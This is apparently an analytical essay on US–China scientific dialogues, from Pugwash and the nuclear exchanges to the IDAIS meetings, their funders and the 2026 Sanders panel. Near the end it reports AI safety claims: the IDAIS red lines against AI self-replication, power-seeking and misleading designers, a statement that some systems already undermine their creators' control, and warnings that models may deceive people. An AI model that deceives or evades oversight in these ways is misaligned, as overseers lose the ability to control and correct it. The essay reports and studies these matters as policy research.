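Zhu had good reason to be suspicious. President Eisenhower's science advisers had recommended a test ban in 1958 because it would preserve an American lead in weapons design, and Kennedy hoped that a ban would stop China from getting the bomb. An official in Beijing could therefore believe that Pugwash helped the two superpowers keep a communist country weak, even though a senator in Washington believed that it served communism. Many of the scientists simply wanted fewer nuclear tests, but a ban restricts least the countries that have already finished testing.

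Pugwash and Rotblat shared the Nobel Peace Prize much later, in 1995. The prize is weak evidence of how governments saw Pugwash during the Cold War, because by 1995 the Soviet Union no longer existed and having once met Soviet scientists did not reduce anyone's influence in Washington. In *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, Gardels credits the conferences with influence on several arms treaties and presents IDAIS as a similar effort. Gardels edits a magazine published by the Berggruen Institute, which hosted the third IDAIS meeting.

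### Why China left and came back

Zhou Peiyuan, a theoretical physicist with a doctorate from the California Institute of Technology, attended four Pugwash conferences between 1957 and 1960. After that, China did not formally take part until 1985.

One explanation is that Beijing came to see the conveners as biased. Eaton had called for American recognition of the communist government and had hosted a Chinese guest at a retreat in 1956. Pugwash's tie to Eaton, which embarrassed the Americans, may have reassured the Chinese. The timing seems to fit, since he lost his influence in the autumn of 1960, just as people close to Kennedy were becoming more prominent.

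State policy explains more of the facts. In *China's "People's Diplomacy" and the Pugwash Conferences*, Barrett uses Chinese archives to show that senior Communist Party officials helped choose the participants, shape what they said and set their goals. These goals included winning over sympathetic foreign scientists, showing solidarity with the Soviet Union and, in 1960, possibly opening a back channel to Kennedy's incoming administration. This control began before the first conference. When Russell sent his manifesto to the geologist Li Siguang in 1955, officials debated the answer for months and drafted replies in Li's name, but Russell never received one.

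The Soviet Union withdrew its experts from China in the summer of 1960, and the two allies were soon quarrelling openly, so solidarity with Moscow was no longer a reason for China to attend Pugwash. Barrett (2022), in *‘Friends and Comrades, We Fight against Imperialism’*, calls 1960 a turning point for China's scientific outreach in general, because of changes abroad and at home. He follows the effects on China's dealings with Pugwash and the World Federation of Scientific Workers, a left-wing body whose founding president was a French communist. If the same changes affected China's dealings with both organisations, Eaton's departure from one of them can't be the main cause.

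Personal relationships lasted better than official ones. Zhou and the British chemist Dorothy Hodgkin were central to the networks that kept some contact alive through China's 25-year absence and helped bring about its return. Those networks evidently survived official hostility, but China's return also required a decision in Beijing. By 1985 the Chinese government was sending students abroad and seeking foreign help with its science.

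The two explanations overlap, because a government's opinion of a convener can be part of its policy. But nothing in Barrett's findings suggests that Beijing stayed away because a campaigner had paid for the meetings. If Chinese officials considered Pugwash biased, it was more likely because of its position on the test ban and its friends in Washington and Moscow.

Chinese participants also did more than speak for their government. A review of Barrett's book *China's Cold War Science Diplomacy* observes that he portrays them mainly as emissaries of the state, but also finds that such conferences gave them real opportunities for scientific exchange.

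### Two nuclear exchanges with China

American scientists later built two other channels with China on nuclear issues. One was a private dialogue on arms control under the National Academy of Sciences, and the other linked the two countries' weapons laboratories.

The private dialogue began with Wolfgang Panofsky, a physicist who was advising the Chinese government on a particle collider. He also chaired the Academy's committee on international security and arms control, which already held similar talks with Soviet scientists. On 23 May 1988 he met about 30 Chinese scientists in Beijing, many of them weapons designers, accompanied only by an American student to take notes. Wang recounts that the first question after his introduction was where his committee's budget came from. Panofsky said it came entirely from private foundations and accumulated general funds.

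He also explained how the committee differed from Pugwash and similar groups, which tried to influence public opinion as well as hold technical discussions. His committee issued no joint statements or public reports on its meetings, though it kept the American government informed. The Chinese asked whether the committee's advice affected government decisions, and he admitted he could not be certain.

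Panofsky was a passionate advocate of arms control, and he told his hosts that American nuclear doctrine had driven the number of weapons too high. At least one participant, the physicist He Zuoxiu, suspected that Panofsky argued against reprocessing used nuclear fuel, which can yield material for bombs, partly to protect the market for American fuel. He Zuoxiu still came to the next meeting that October.

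Panofsky had help from T. D. Lee, a Chinese American Nobel laureate whom both sides trusted. Lee had gone to the United States in 1946 in the same small group of students as Zhu Guangya. He arranged a lunch for Panofsky and Zhu, and wrote to a powerful Chinese marshal to vouch for Panofsky's goodwill. Even so, Zhu needed clearance from the Central Military Commission, which controls China's armed forces. Zhu stayed out of the formal sessions of the October meeting, but the Chinese participants reported to him every night and he suggested questions for the next day.

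In 1991 Zhu became chairman of a Chinese group set up as a counterpart to Panofsky's committee. He declined to seek money from foreign foundations for it. He was apparently willing to talk to Americans whose meetings private donors funded, but not to depend on such donors himself. The meetings stopped after the crackdown in Tiananmen Square in 1989 and resumed in California in October 1991. The two groups were still working together in 2008, when they published a glossary of nuclear security terms.

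The laboratory exchange grew out of scientific visits in the late 1970s. The Foreign Service Journal (2026) reports that Americans from the weapons laboratories and the Department of Energy, including intelligence staff, eventually saw nearly all of China's nuclear weapon facilities. What they learned about the test tunnels later helped the United States estimate the power of Chinese weapons. In the 1990s Siegfried Hecker, director of the Los Alamos laboratory, led a programme meant to help China keep its weapons secure and to draw it into international arms control. The programme ended after a US House committee chaired by Christopher Cox alleged in 1999 that China had stolen American warhead designs.

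| | Laboratory exchange | National Academy dialogue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| American participants | Staff of government laboratories | Scientists in a private capacity, some of them weapons designers |
| What they exchanged | Visits to facilities, and methods of securing and tracking nuclear material | Papers and arguments about arms control |
| What it needed from Washington | Money and permission | Little beyond tolerance |
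| Main interruption | Ended after the espionage allegations of 1999 | Stopped after June 1989, resumed in 1991 |

The laboratory exchange collapsed in a political scandal even though no campaign group backed it, so a channel can fail this way without any advocacy tie. The most obvious difference from the Academy's dialogue is that people in the exchange toured each other's weapons sites, which made accusations of spying easy to make and hard to disprove, whatever happened on the visits. Critics had much less to use against the Academy's dialogue. Its participants exchanged opinions and published nothing about their meetings, and Congress could not end it simply by refusing to fund it.

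Panofsky argued openly for arms control, so the Academy's success should not be credited to neutrality. His work on the collider had earned him respect in China, and keeping out of the newspapers probably protected him in both countries. But these are only two cases, and they differ in many other ways. A scandal involving a member of Panofsky's committee might have ended the private dialogue too.

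### Experiments on scientists who advocate

In an experiment, researchers can show people the same scientist with and without a political position and compare their responses. Historical cases don't allow this comparison, because no one can observe what would have happened to the same convener without the advocacy tie. The existing experiments measure what the general public thinks of scientists.

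In *Does Engagement in Advocacy Hurt the Credibility of Scientists?* (2017), Kotcher, Myers and colleagues randomly assigned 1,235 Americans to read one of six statements by a fictional climate scientist. The statements ranged from plain information to support for a specific policy. People rated the scientist about equally credible in five of the six versions, including one calling for limits on carbon dioxide from power plants. He lost credibility only when he called for more nuclear power stations. None of the statements significantly changed trust in climate scientists as a whole.

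The two policies were equally specific, so specificity cannot explain the loss of credibility. Perhaps readers disliked nuclear power, or did not expect a climate scientist to support it. The experiment included only one unpopular position, so it is hard to choose between these explanations. But the result counts against the idea that taking any position makes a scientist less believable.

Taking sides in an election damaged credibility much more clearly. The journal Nature endorsed Joe Biden for president in 2020. For *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19* (2023), Floyd Zhang surveyed more than 4,000 Americans and told a random subset about the endorsement. Trump supporters who learned of it trusted Nature much less, and far fewer of them asked to see its articles on vaccines when offered them. They also trusted scientists in general somewhat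 less. Biden supporters' trust rose only slightly, if at all, and the endorsement seems to have changed few opinions of either candidate.

Together, the two experiments fit the distinction between impartiality and neutrality fairly well. Kotcher and colleagues detected no loss of credibility when a scientist supported emission limits, whereas endorsing one of two rivals alienated the other's followers. Such an endorsement is more like favoring one country over another than like giving an opinion about a policy. The fit is only approximate, because climate policy is itself a partisan subject in the United States.

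Many people also support scientists taking part in politics. Cologna, Mede and colleagues (2025) surveyed 71,922 people for *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries*, and about 52% agreed that scientists should be more involved in making policy. But people who like the idea in general may dislike it when a scientist opposes their own party. A general question would not have predicted how strongly the Trump supporters in Zhang's experiment reacted to a particular endorsement.

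These survey experiments are weak evidence of how a Chinese ministry or an American senator would react to a scientist's advocacy. Survey respondents have nothing at stake and form an impression in a few minutes from a short text. A ministry can ask its own scientists and intelligence services about a convener, and it has to consider whether attending would serve the state. A senator may privately think a scientist is honest and still attack him if the attack wins votes.

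Averages are also misleading here. If an advocacy tie changes the opinion of only one person in a hundred, but that person is the official who approves travel to the meeting, a survey will find almost no effect even though the dialogue loses its Chinese delegation. In 1988, Zhu and his superiors made the decisions that mattered most for Panofsky's dialogue. The experiments also measure whether people believe what a scientist says about a subject, but someone deciding whether to attend a private meeting has other concerns, such as whether the convener will keep participants' remarks confidential.

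Researchers could get more direct evidence from a small experiment on former officials and past dialogue participants. They could describe the same planned meeting to everyone, vary only who is paying for it, and ask each person whether they would attend or accept a briefing afterwards. Americans would be fairly easy to recruit, but former Chinese officials would be much harder and might be reluctant to answer a foreign researcher candidly.

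## Funders, campaigners and the AI dialogues

Several foundations and rich individuals, who mostly stay out of the news, pay for the AI dialogues, whereas the first Pugwash conferences had a single patron, Cyrus Eaton. The two largest known backers of the scientists' dialogue, IDAIS, also fund groups that campaign on AI policy, including one that wants to halt the development of the most powerful systems. The donors publish lists of their grants.

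### Who pays for IDAIS

The Safe AI Forum, a non-profit, runs IDAIS. It began in 2023 as a project of FAR.AI, an AI safety research group. Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk helped FAR.AI develop the first meeting and later founded the Forum, according to FAR.AI's *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*. Heide also co-wrote the 2023 guide that told organisers to look for non-partisan funding. In May 2025, *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* announced that the Forum had completed its move to independence, though FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, had joined its board in a personal capacity.

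Three donors' records show about $2.7 million in grants for the Forum or IDAIS. Open Philanthropy's *Safe AI Forum operating expenses* reports two grants. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which recommends grants for the Estonian programmer and investor Jaan Tallinn to make, lists two more from 2024. The Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* lists grants of $300,000 in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026 for IDAIS.

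| Donor | Stated purpose | Amount | Share of the known total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving | The Forum's work on AI policy | $1,167,513 | 43% |
| Jaan Tallinn | General support of IDAIS ($500,000) and of the Forum ($580,000) | $1,080,000 | 40% |
| Packard Foundation | IDAIS | $450,000 | 17% |

The Forum may have other income, and Tallinn's figures are recommendations, a few of which can fall through for practical reasons.

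Tallinn draws on other people's assessments when he chooses recipients. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) explains how he came to support the Forum with $580,000. Twelve people studied the applications and estimated how much good each additional dollar would do for each applicant. Tallinn decided how far to defer to each of them and could adjust the final amounts. Six recommenders in the main track accounted for $545,000 of the Forum's money. Those in the two smaller tracks, which focused on fairness and on freedom, recommended nothing for it.

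General support lets the Forum decide how to spend the money, and none of the donors asks for a joint statement or a policy position in their short descriptions. Open Philanthropy's wording could still cause trouble. A Chinese official who looked it up would find that an American donor had paid for "work on AI policy", which sounds more like lobbying than a meeting of scientists.

### What else the donors support

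Tallinn helped found the Future of Life Institute, the campaign group led by Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Tegmark organised the 2023 open letter that asked AI laboratories to pause for at least six months. The institute and Tallinn have also funded some of the same groups. For example, the Survival and Flourishing Fund lists $252,000 from the institute and $1,000 from Tallinn for the Oxford China Policy Lab in its late 2023 grant round.

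Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, is the main source of Open Philanthropy's money. Good Ventures, the foundation he started with his wife, also publishes the grants to the Safe AI Forum. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 list names him and Tallinn as donors to PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the most powerful AI. Tallinn's share was $1,017,000 and Moskovitz's was $480,000. Their combined $1,497,000 for PauseAI is equal to more than half of the known grants to the Safe AI Forum.

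The donors behind about 83% of the known money for IDAIS also pay for a campaign to pause AI. The tie is indirect, because PauseAI does not fund the dialogue and so has no grant to withdraw. Tallinn and Moskovitz could withdraw their grants, and a convener who hopes for another may anticipate their wishes without being asked. The lists show that the money exists, but not whether it has changed an agenda or an invitation.

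Other grants on the same list might worry a Chinese official more. In the 2024 batch that included $500,000 for IDAIS, Tallinn gave the Center for AI Safety $300,000 for research relevant to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the American agency that administers export controls. He also put about $2.7 million that year into a special round for "flexible hardware-enabled governors", mechanisms built into chips to limit how the chips can be used. Like chip tracking, these mechanisms could help enforce either an international agreement or American export controls.

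The donors also support organisations that concentrate on American security. Open Philanthropy gave the RAND Corporation $6 million, which RAND's chief executive assigned to a centre for technology and security policy. Tallinn gave the same centre about $1 million in 2025. Packard is also tied to the AI industry through a fund for safety research, which it paid for together with Tallinn, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and others, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*.

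The advice on how to run AI dialogues also depends on some of this money. Open Philanthropy, Tallinn and Moskovitz have all supported IAPS, which recommended topics for track two dialogues. Tallinn's list for 2025 also includes $311,000 for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, which recommended topics too. Founders Pledge studies dialogues and helps to fund them. These organisations' work is careful and often critical, but an organisation has little incentive to conclude that its donors should fund something else.

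The dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua has different funders. Hass and Kahl credit the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, an Australian philanthropy. Berggruen also hosted the third IDAIS meeting, so it has supported both of the best-known dialogues. The praise for IDAIS in Berggruen's magazine is mild advocacy for dialogue itself and for the idea that AI safety benefits everyone.

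### A panel on Capitol Hill

Senator Bernie Sanders brought campaigners and Chinese experts together for a 75-minute panel in the US Capitol on 29 April 2026. It was not a track two dialogue, because a politician ran it and anyone could watch. But Xue Lan of Tsinghua and Zeng Yi of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, two of the Chinese experts most involved in international talks, took part. They joined by video at 7 a.m. on 30 April, China time, as Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026) explains, so Chinese accounts give the later date. The speakers in the room were Tegmark and David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal.

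Sanders was campaigning on AI himself. In March he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had proposed a ban on building AI data centres until Congress passed broader rules. Congressional staff and progressive activists made up most of the audience, according to Responsible Statecraft.

The two Western speakers were more pessimistic than the Chinese speakers. Tegmark put the risk of ending civilisation well above 20% if development continued without regulation, and Krueger put it above 50%. In the transcript in Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*, Zeng agrees that nobody yet knows how to keep superintelligence safe, and recalls that he, Xue and Tegmark all backed a public statement against developing it. But he disagrees with Krueger about the future, and hopes that people can eventually build an AI that cares about them. He also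 warns that proving an AI system completely safe may be mathematically impossible.

Xue spent much of his time explaining Chinese regulation, which he said still had weaknesses. He called the idea of an AI race between the two countries an "inaccurate narrative" and proposed "safe zones" where their scientists could develop standards and protocols together. He also wanted the two countries to help poorer ones get access to AI.

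In the remarks that Pekingnology collected, neither Chinese speaker mentions data centres, export controls or Sanders's bill, and neither asks the United States to slow down alone. Zeng says scientists need to keep "a very independent role" and tell the truth from the perspective of science instead of benefit. He evidently saw no conflict between this and appearing with Tegmark, since he went on to describe all four speakers as people from science and science policy.

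Sanders also quoted Andrew Yao, a main convener of IDAIS who was not on the panel, on the danger that advanced models will deceive people. A campaigner can connect himself with a dialogue by quoting one of its leaders, who can do little about it.

### The reaction in Washington

Before the panel began, Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, accused Sanders on X of "inviting foreign nationals to tell the United States how to regulate AI". According to Domino Theory's *Report Alleges Chinese Influence Behind the AI Data Center Pushback*, he compared this to asking Hugo Chávez, the late Venezuelan president, how to run the economy. He added that the real threat to AI safety was letting any country other than the United States set the global standard.

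The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen also objected to the Chinese guests. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes his earlier essay against AI safety regulation, in which he calls Chinese global dominance "the single greatest risk of AI". Sanders answered both men before the event, telling reporters that if Trump could sit down with Xi, leading American scientists could sit down with Chinese ones, as Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026) reports.

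Others in Washington also objected. Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, told Fox News that he respected Sanders's concerns about AI but that Americans should not partner with foreign adversaries in discussing them. Representative Pat Harrigan pointed to Tsinghua's ties to the Communist Party, also according to Fox News' *Bernie Sanders' plans to schmooze with top Beijing AI experts ignites backlash*. Rick Crawford, the chairman of the House Intelligence Committee, called Sanders a threat to national security, according to Particle News' *House Intel Chair Calls Sanders a National Security Threat Over AI Panel*. A Washington Post editorial called Sanders's idea of cooperation a dangerous fantasy.

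These critics objected to Sanders and his Chinese guests, and paid much less attention to the campaigners beside them. *Bernie's Beijing Panel and the Horseshoe AI Doomers*, in the partisan newsletter The Dossier, is an exception. It attacks Tegmark and the Future of Life Institute by name and links them to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has given a lot of money to AI safety. The article also claims that an American slowdown would benefit only China.

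Bessent was willing to discuss AI risks with China. Fifteen days after the panel, he was at the Beijing summit describing the planned protocol on the most powerful models (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). In June he said that the Chinese were willing to talk only because the United States was ahead (news report on the website of Senator Banks's office, 2026). In September he personally proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). He seems to have objected to who was talking and on what terms. Sanders would probably have faced the same attack if he had invited two American professors with no links to any campaign.

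Sanders tried to connect the panel with the official talks. In the *Sanders Statement on Upcoming U.S.-China AI Talks* of 11 May, he gave the scientists' warnings as his reason for welcoming the talks and asked the two presidents to let top scientists work out "AI redlines". But the panel is very unlikely to have put AI on the leaders' agenda, because Sanders said at the event that Trump and Xi were already expected to discuss it.

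### The Bitcoin Policy Institute's report

On 18 May the Bitcoin Policy Institute, an advocacy group for digital currency and American computing infrastructure, published the most detailed attack. *Foreign Influence in the Campaign against American AI* (2026) calls the panel the "culmination" of a foreign influence campaign. Its author, Sam Lyman, had been Bessent's chief speechwriter and before that worked for Riot Platforms, a digital asset and AI infrastructure company. He has at least as many ties to an interested party as the people he criticises.

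Lyman describes three sources of influence:

- Chinese and Russian state media, which have published stories against American data centres.
- American non-profit groups funded by Neville Roy Singham, an American businessman living in Shanghai, which oppose export controls as well as data centres.
- Foreign billionaires, whose foundations have given money to American groups that signed a letter demanding a moratorium on data centres.

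Much of Lyman's account of the fight over data centres rests on published articles, tax filings and lists of grants, so it deserves to be taken seriously. His evidence for a link to the panel is much weaker. He shows that Xue advises China's State Council and that both Chinese speakers have appeared in state media, and listeners should know about these ties to the Chinese state. But he gives no evidence that any of the three sources paid for the panel, proposed its speakers or wrote what they said. He also leaves it to the authorities to find out whether the three coordinate.

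He makes mistakes about Xue as well. He claims that on the panel Xue repeated China's case against export controls, but Xue's collected remarks do not mention them. He also says that Xue gave a television interview less than three months before the panel, but the interview took place in February 2025, fourteen months before it.

Lyman does not mention the Future of Life Institute, Tegmark or IDAIS, even though one foreign donor, Tallinn, connects all of them. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's list of grants includes $223,000 from Tallinn for Tegmark's research group in 2023 and $1 million for Krueger's in 2021. Those grants don't show that Tallinn had anything to do with the panel either. But an opponent would use this kind of evidence, and it is significant that Lyman made a seventeen-minute report on foreign money without it.

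Nonzero's *AI and the New McCarthyism* attributes such attacks to technology investors, including Andreessen, who it argues fund efforts to portray critics of AI as traitors because those critics threaten their business. Nonzero plainly sympathises with Sanders, and some people who fear Chinese AI have no money at stake. But Lyman's career fits the argument, and Samm Sacks, who attends track two meetings in China, told Transformer that in Washington one can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". If commercial interests drive the attacks, conveners who drop their advocacy ties will gain little protection if they still recommend cooperation with China.

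### The letters from Congress

On 21 July 2026, six members of the House of Representatives cited the Bitcoin Policy Institute's report in a letter to the acting attorney general, which Representative Gooden's office (2026) published. They asked the Justice Department to investigate groups with foreign links that try to influence policy on AI infrastructure, and to check whether any should register as foreign agents. They also cited an OpenAI report about Chinese influence operations in American debates on AI.

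The letter concerns campaigns over data centres and export controls. It does not mention the panel, Sanders, Xue or Zeng. The earlier letters from congressional committees that Lyman lists were about Singham's network and its tax status. So it would be wrong to say that Congress investigated the panel, or a dialogue, over a tie to AI safety campaigners.

The July letter could still affect a convener. Its signatories asked whether organisations that publicly advocate on export controls should register under the Foreign Agents Registration Act, which covers people who act in the United States on behalf of foreign interests. A think tank that criticises the controls and also runs a dialogue with a Chinese university might worry that the department would read that request broadly enough to include it, even if it took no money from any campaign.

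| Critic | Main complaint | Mentions the Future of Life Institute? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scott Bessent | Foreign nationals advising Americans on regulation | Not in the post that reporters quoted |
| Bitcoin Policy Institute | Foreign influence against data centres, with the panel as its high point | No |
| Six House members | Foreign influence on AI infrastructure and export controls | No |
| The Dossier | An alliance of Sanders, Chinese officials and AI safety campaigners | Yes |

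### Harm to reputation and harm to trust

The attacks damaged reputations in Washington, or at least were meant to. The critics' statements are not evidence that the attacks also damaged trust inside any dialogue, because none of these critics was writing as a member of one.

The best available evidence from the Chinese side is *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026), a favourable account published a week after the panel by Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, which Xue runs. It introduces Tegmark as the founder of the Future of Life Institute and praises the "rare alignment" between Chinese and American scholars. A university is unlikely to express regrets in a news item, and we can't tell from this one what ministries said to Xue in private. Still, if the institute had thought the connection compromising, it could easily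 have described Tegmark only as a professor.

Other contacts continued, including the track two meetings that Sacks attended that summer and the Track 1.5 Dialogue in August, so the panel evidently did not lead China to stop talking to Americans outside government. But these meetings involve mostly different people, so they cannot show whether Xue or Zeng became more cautious about speaking alongside campaigners.

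Stronger evidence of harm would be a participant who turned down an invitation and gave the tie as the reason. A ministry refusing permission to travel or a former official leaving a delegation would also count. Pugwash came close to providing such evidence when prominent Americans stayed away from its 1960 Moscow conference. The public response to the Sanders panel is much weaker evidence because it consists of posts, articles and letters.

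The most plausible damage is lost access to officials. Bessent leads the official AI talks for the United States, and scientists in a dialogue would like him to hear their ideas. If he associates AI safety with Sanders, he may be less willing to accept a briefing from them. At least one safety campaigner, Brendan Steinhauser, seems to have understood this. His group, the Alliance for Secure AI, tries to win over conservatives. Axios' *Sanders splits with Washington on AI arms race with China* quotes him as saying that the government must talk to China "from a position of strength". Steinhauser might be more useful than Sanders to a convener who wants to reach Republican officials, but he would be harder to present to a Chinese delegation because he also called the Chinese Communist Party an adversary.

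### The charge from the other direction

Critics on the left have accused some of the same donors of being too hostile to China. In 2024, Jacobin's *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China* argued that groups close to effective altruism had pushed the Biden administration into treating AI as an arms race. Its main example is the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University that Open Philanthropy funded. Former members of the centre held senior posts in the White House when the United States restricted chip exports to China in October 2022. Jacobin claims these restrictions appeared to be the centre's work, because its people had discussed using export controls to slow Chinese AI.

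This shows that people with those opinions had access, but not that they or their donor decided the policy. Officials had military and commercial reasons to restrict chips regardless of who funded Georgetown, and an administration that wants such a policy will tend to hire people who already support it.

Even so, the accusation may matter more for a dialogue with China than anything said about Sanders. Open Philanthropy funded an organisation that Jacobin blames for the chip restrictions, and it is also the largest known donor to the organisation that invites Chinese scientists to IDAIS. A suspicious official in Beijing could conclude that the same people want to weaken Chinese AI with export controls and then discuss pausing it, while a suspicious congressman could conclude from the grants to PauseAI that they want to weaken American AI. Pugwash faced a similar pair of accusations over the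 test ban.

The two readings of the donors' purpose can't both be right. The simplest explanation is that a large donor funds people who disagree with each other. Open Philanthropy and Tallinn have funded researchers who study cooperation with China and others who want to stay ahead of it. They may think both kinds of work would reduce the danger from AI. If so, their intentions are fairly impartial between the two countries, but participants in the dialogues see particular grants, and each side will notice the ones that could hurt it.

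### Chinese reactions to proposals for a slowdown

In 2026 calls to slow down AI began to come from inside the American industry. In July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a petition asking the US government to help "pace" development, according to Euronews' *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* (2026). By September American policy experts were discussing a wider call to "pace the frontier". The Center for American Progress, a think tank in Washington, wanted the American and Chinese governments to explore the idea but wrote that nobody yet knew how either would respond.

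Anthropic, one of the leading companies, had already described a conditional pause. Liu and Yuan of Fudan University summarised the idea fairly for Chinese readers. A single laboratory that stopped would fall behind without making the world much safer, so leading laboratories in several countries would have to stop together, and others would need a way to check that they had. The United States and China would both need to take part. But Liu and Yuan also described Anthropic's interest in safety as "long-term positioning" and as a "narrative" that the company had been constructing for years. They took the proposal seriously without assuming that the company's stated motive was its real one.

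Anthropic had given Chinese readers reasons for doubt. In September 2025 it restricted the use of its models by Chinese-controlled companies. That December its head of national security testified to the Senate on how to counter China (Chhabra 2025, *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*). The company later accused three Chinese laboratories of copying its models through distillation. *China Reacts to Anthropic-DoW*, a review of Chinese commentary, found that people in China saw the accusation as hypocritical politics, and that Beijing regarded Anthropic as the most hawkish AI company. When the Trump administration blacklisted Anthropic a few days after the accusation, the most common response on Chinese social media was to find it ironic.

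In early 2025, a Chinese engineer attacked the views of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, arguing in Geopolitechs' *The Global Diffusion of AI Is Now Irreversible* that export controls may change the pace of competition but cannot stop AI from spreading. Some Westerners also distrust Anthropic on this subject and have made similar criticisms. *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, an issue of the newsletter ChinAI, compares the company's policy papers to religious dogma.

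A reader who already thinks a company wants to hold China back will ask whether its proposed pause would do the same, especially if it left the leader ahead. But most of these reactions came before September, and from commentators rather than officials or members of a dialogue. They explain why people in China might distrust a call from American companies, but they don't show how the government would answer a formal proposal.

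Zeng and Xue both publicly supported a statement against superintelligence that goes further than Anthropic's conditional pause, and they defended their concerns beside the founder of the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group. The institute wants to restrain laboratories everywhere, while Anthropic builds frontier models and has told the Senate how to stay ahead of China. The difference in response to the two proposals fits the view that participants care more about whether a convener favours one country than about whether it campaigns. The fit is only rough, because two prominent scholars are not typical of Chinese opinion and nobody asked the same people about both proposals.

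Lyman and Jacobin passed over the IDAIS donors' ties to Anthropic. Tallinn led the company's first major funding round in 2021, and Moskovitz also invested. The organisers of IDAIS may find these ties harder to explain in Beijing than the same donors' gifts to PauseAI.

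## Joint statements and rules for keeping dialogue apart from advocacy

The donors behind IDAIS pay for campaigns, and the scientists who attend its meetings do some campaigning too. They have ended each of their five meetings with a statement about what governments should do. In Beijing, Venice and Shanghai, they presented the statement to officials or other policymakers in person. If advocacy means taking a position on policy and trying to persuade governments to adopt it, IDAIS has done it since its first meeting.

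This doesn't disqualify it as track two, which Montville thought should include educating the public. But Rabinowitch warned the Pugwash organisers that to serve as an indirect channel between governments, a group needs the trust of their establishments, even though it can rouse public opinion without being respectable. Panofsky's committee chose to be a channel and issued no statements, while IDAIS is trying to be a channel and also rouse public opinion.

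### From Oxford to London

Four scientists convened the first meeting in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, near Oxford. They were Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the Chinese search company Baidu who had founded an AI institute at Tsinghua. *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), published by Russell's research group, CHAI, lists 19 signatories, four of whom worked at Chinese institutions. Max Tegmark signed as president of the Future of Life Institute, so IDAIS included a campaigner from its first meeting.

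The Safe AI Forum held the second meeting in March 2024 with the Beijing Academy of AI. Just over half of the signatories of IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) came from China, including the chief executive of the AI company Zhipu and the head of research at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. The statement proposed five "red lines": no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval, seek undue power, give substantial help in designing weapons of mass destruction, carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own, or consistently mislead its designers and regulators about whether it might do any of these things. The next day the signatories presented the proposal to senior Chinese officials and company heads. According to the organisers' account, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), the officials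 were enthusiastic.

The Berggruen Institute co-hosted the third meeting, in Venice that September. The scientists now wanted developers to submit a "safety case", a documented argument that a system is very unlikely to cause harm. The Oxford signatories had called AI safety a "global public good" a year earlier, but Gardels presents the Venice result as the first consensus between leading scientists from East and West on regulating AI as a global public good.

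The Forum's partners for its fourth meeting, in July 2025, were the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, which Yao heads, and the Shanghai AI Lab. Bengio, Yao, Xue Lan, Fu Ying and the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton signed the joint statement. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* points out that earlier signatories had mostly described future risks, while this group wrote that some systems can already undermine their creators' attempts to control them, and tend to do so. Concordia's chief executive, Brian Tse, also signed.

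The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative co-hosted the fifth meeting at the Royal Society in London on 17–19 April 2026. The four founders were among those who signed the London Declaration, according to Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). The signatories were now mainly concerned with people who misuse AI, and mentioned systems escaping control only as a later danger. They predict that within a year terrorists, criminals and lone individuals with very few resources will gain some of the cyberattack capabilities of states. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) includes the text in English and Chinese.

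| Meeting | Safety research | Dangerous models | International arrangements |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Oxford, 2023 | A third of leading developers' AI research budgets | Immediate shutdown of any system that crosses a red line | A coordination process |
| Beijing, 2024 | The same share from developers and government funders | Registration, and proof that a model will not cross the five red lines | Access to world markets only if a country's rules pass an international audit |
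| Venice, 2024 | Global funds that grow to a third of AI research and development | A safety case, which independent experts might have to approve | A body of national safety authorities, with market access as a possible penalty |
| Shanghai, 2025 | Systems that are safe by design | Tests before release and monitoring afterwards | Verifiable red lines, and a body to coordinate standards |
| London, 2026 | Sustained public funding, with no figure | Tests and delayed release above a threshold, under a "legal compact" | Shared information on threats, and mandatory screening of DNA orders |

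The demands have become more specific and generally more modest. The London signatories wanted some releases delayed, though not necessarily permanently, and did not ask for a general pause. They left open whether their legal compact would be a treaty, national law or something else. Terrorists and criminals are also a common enemy of the two governments, and in the trust game a common enemy lowers the amount of trust they need.

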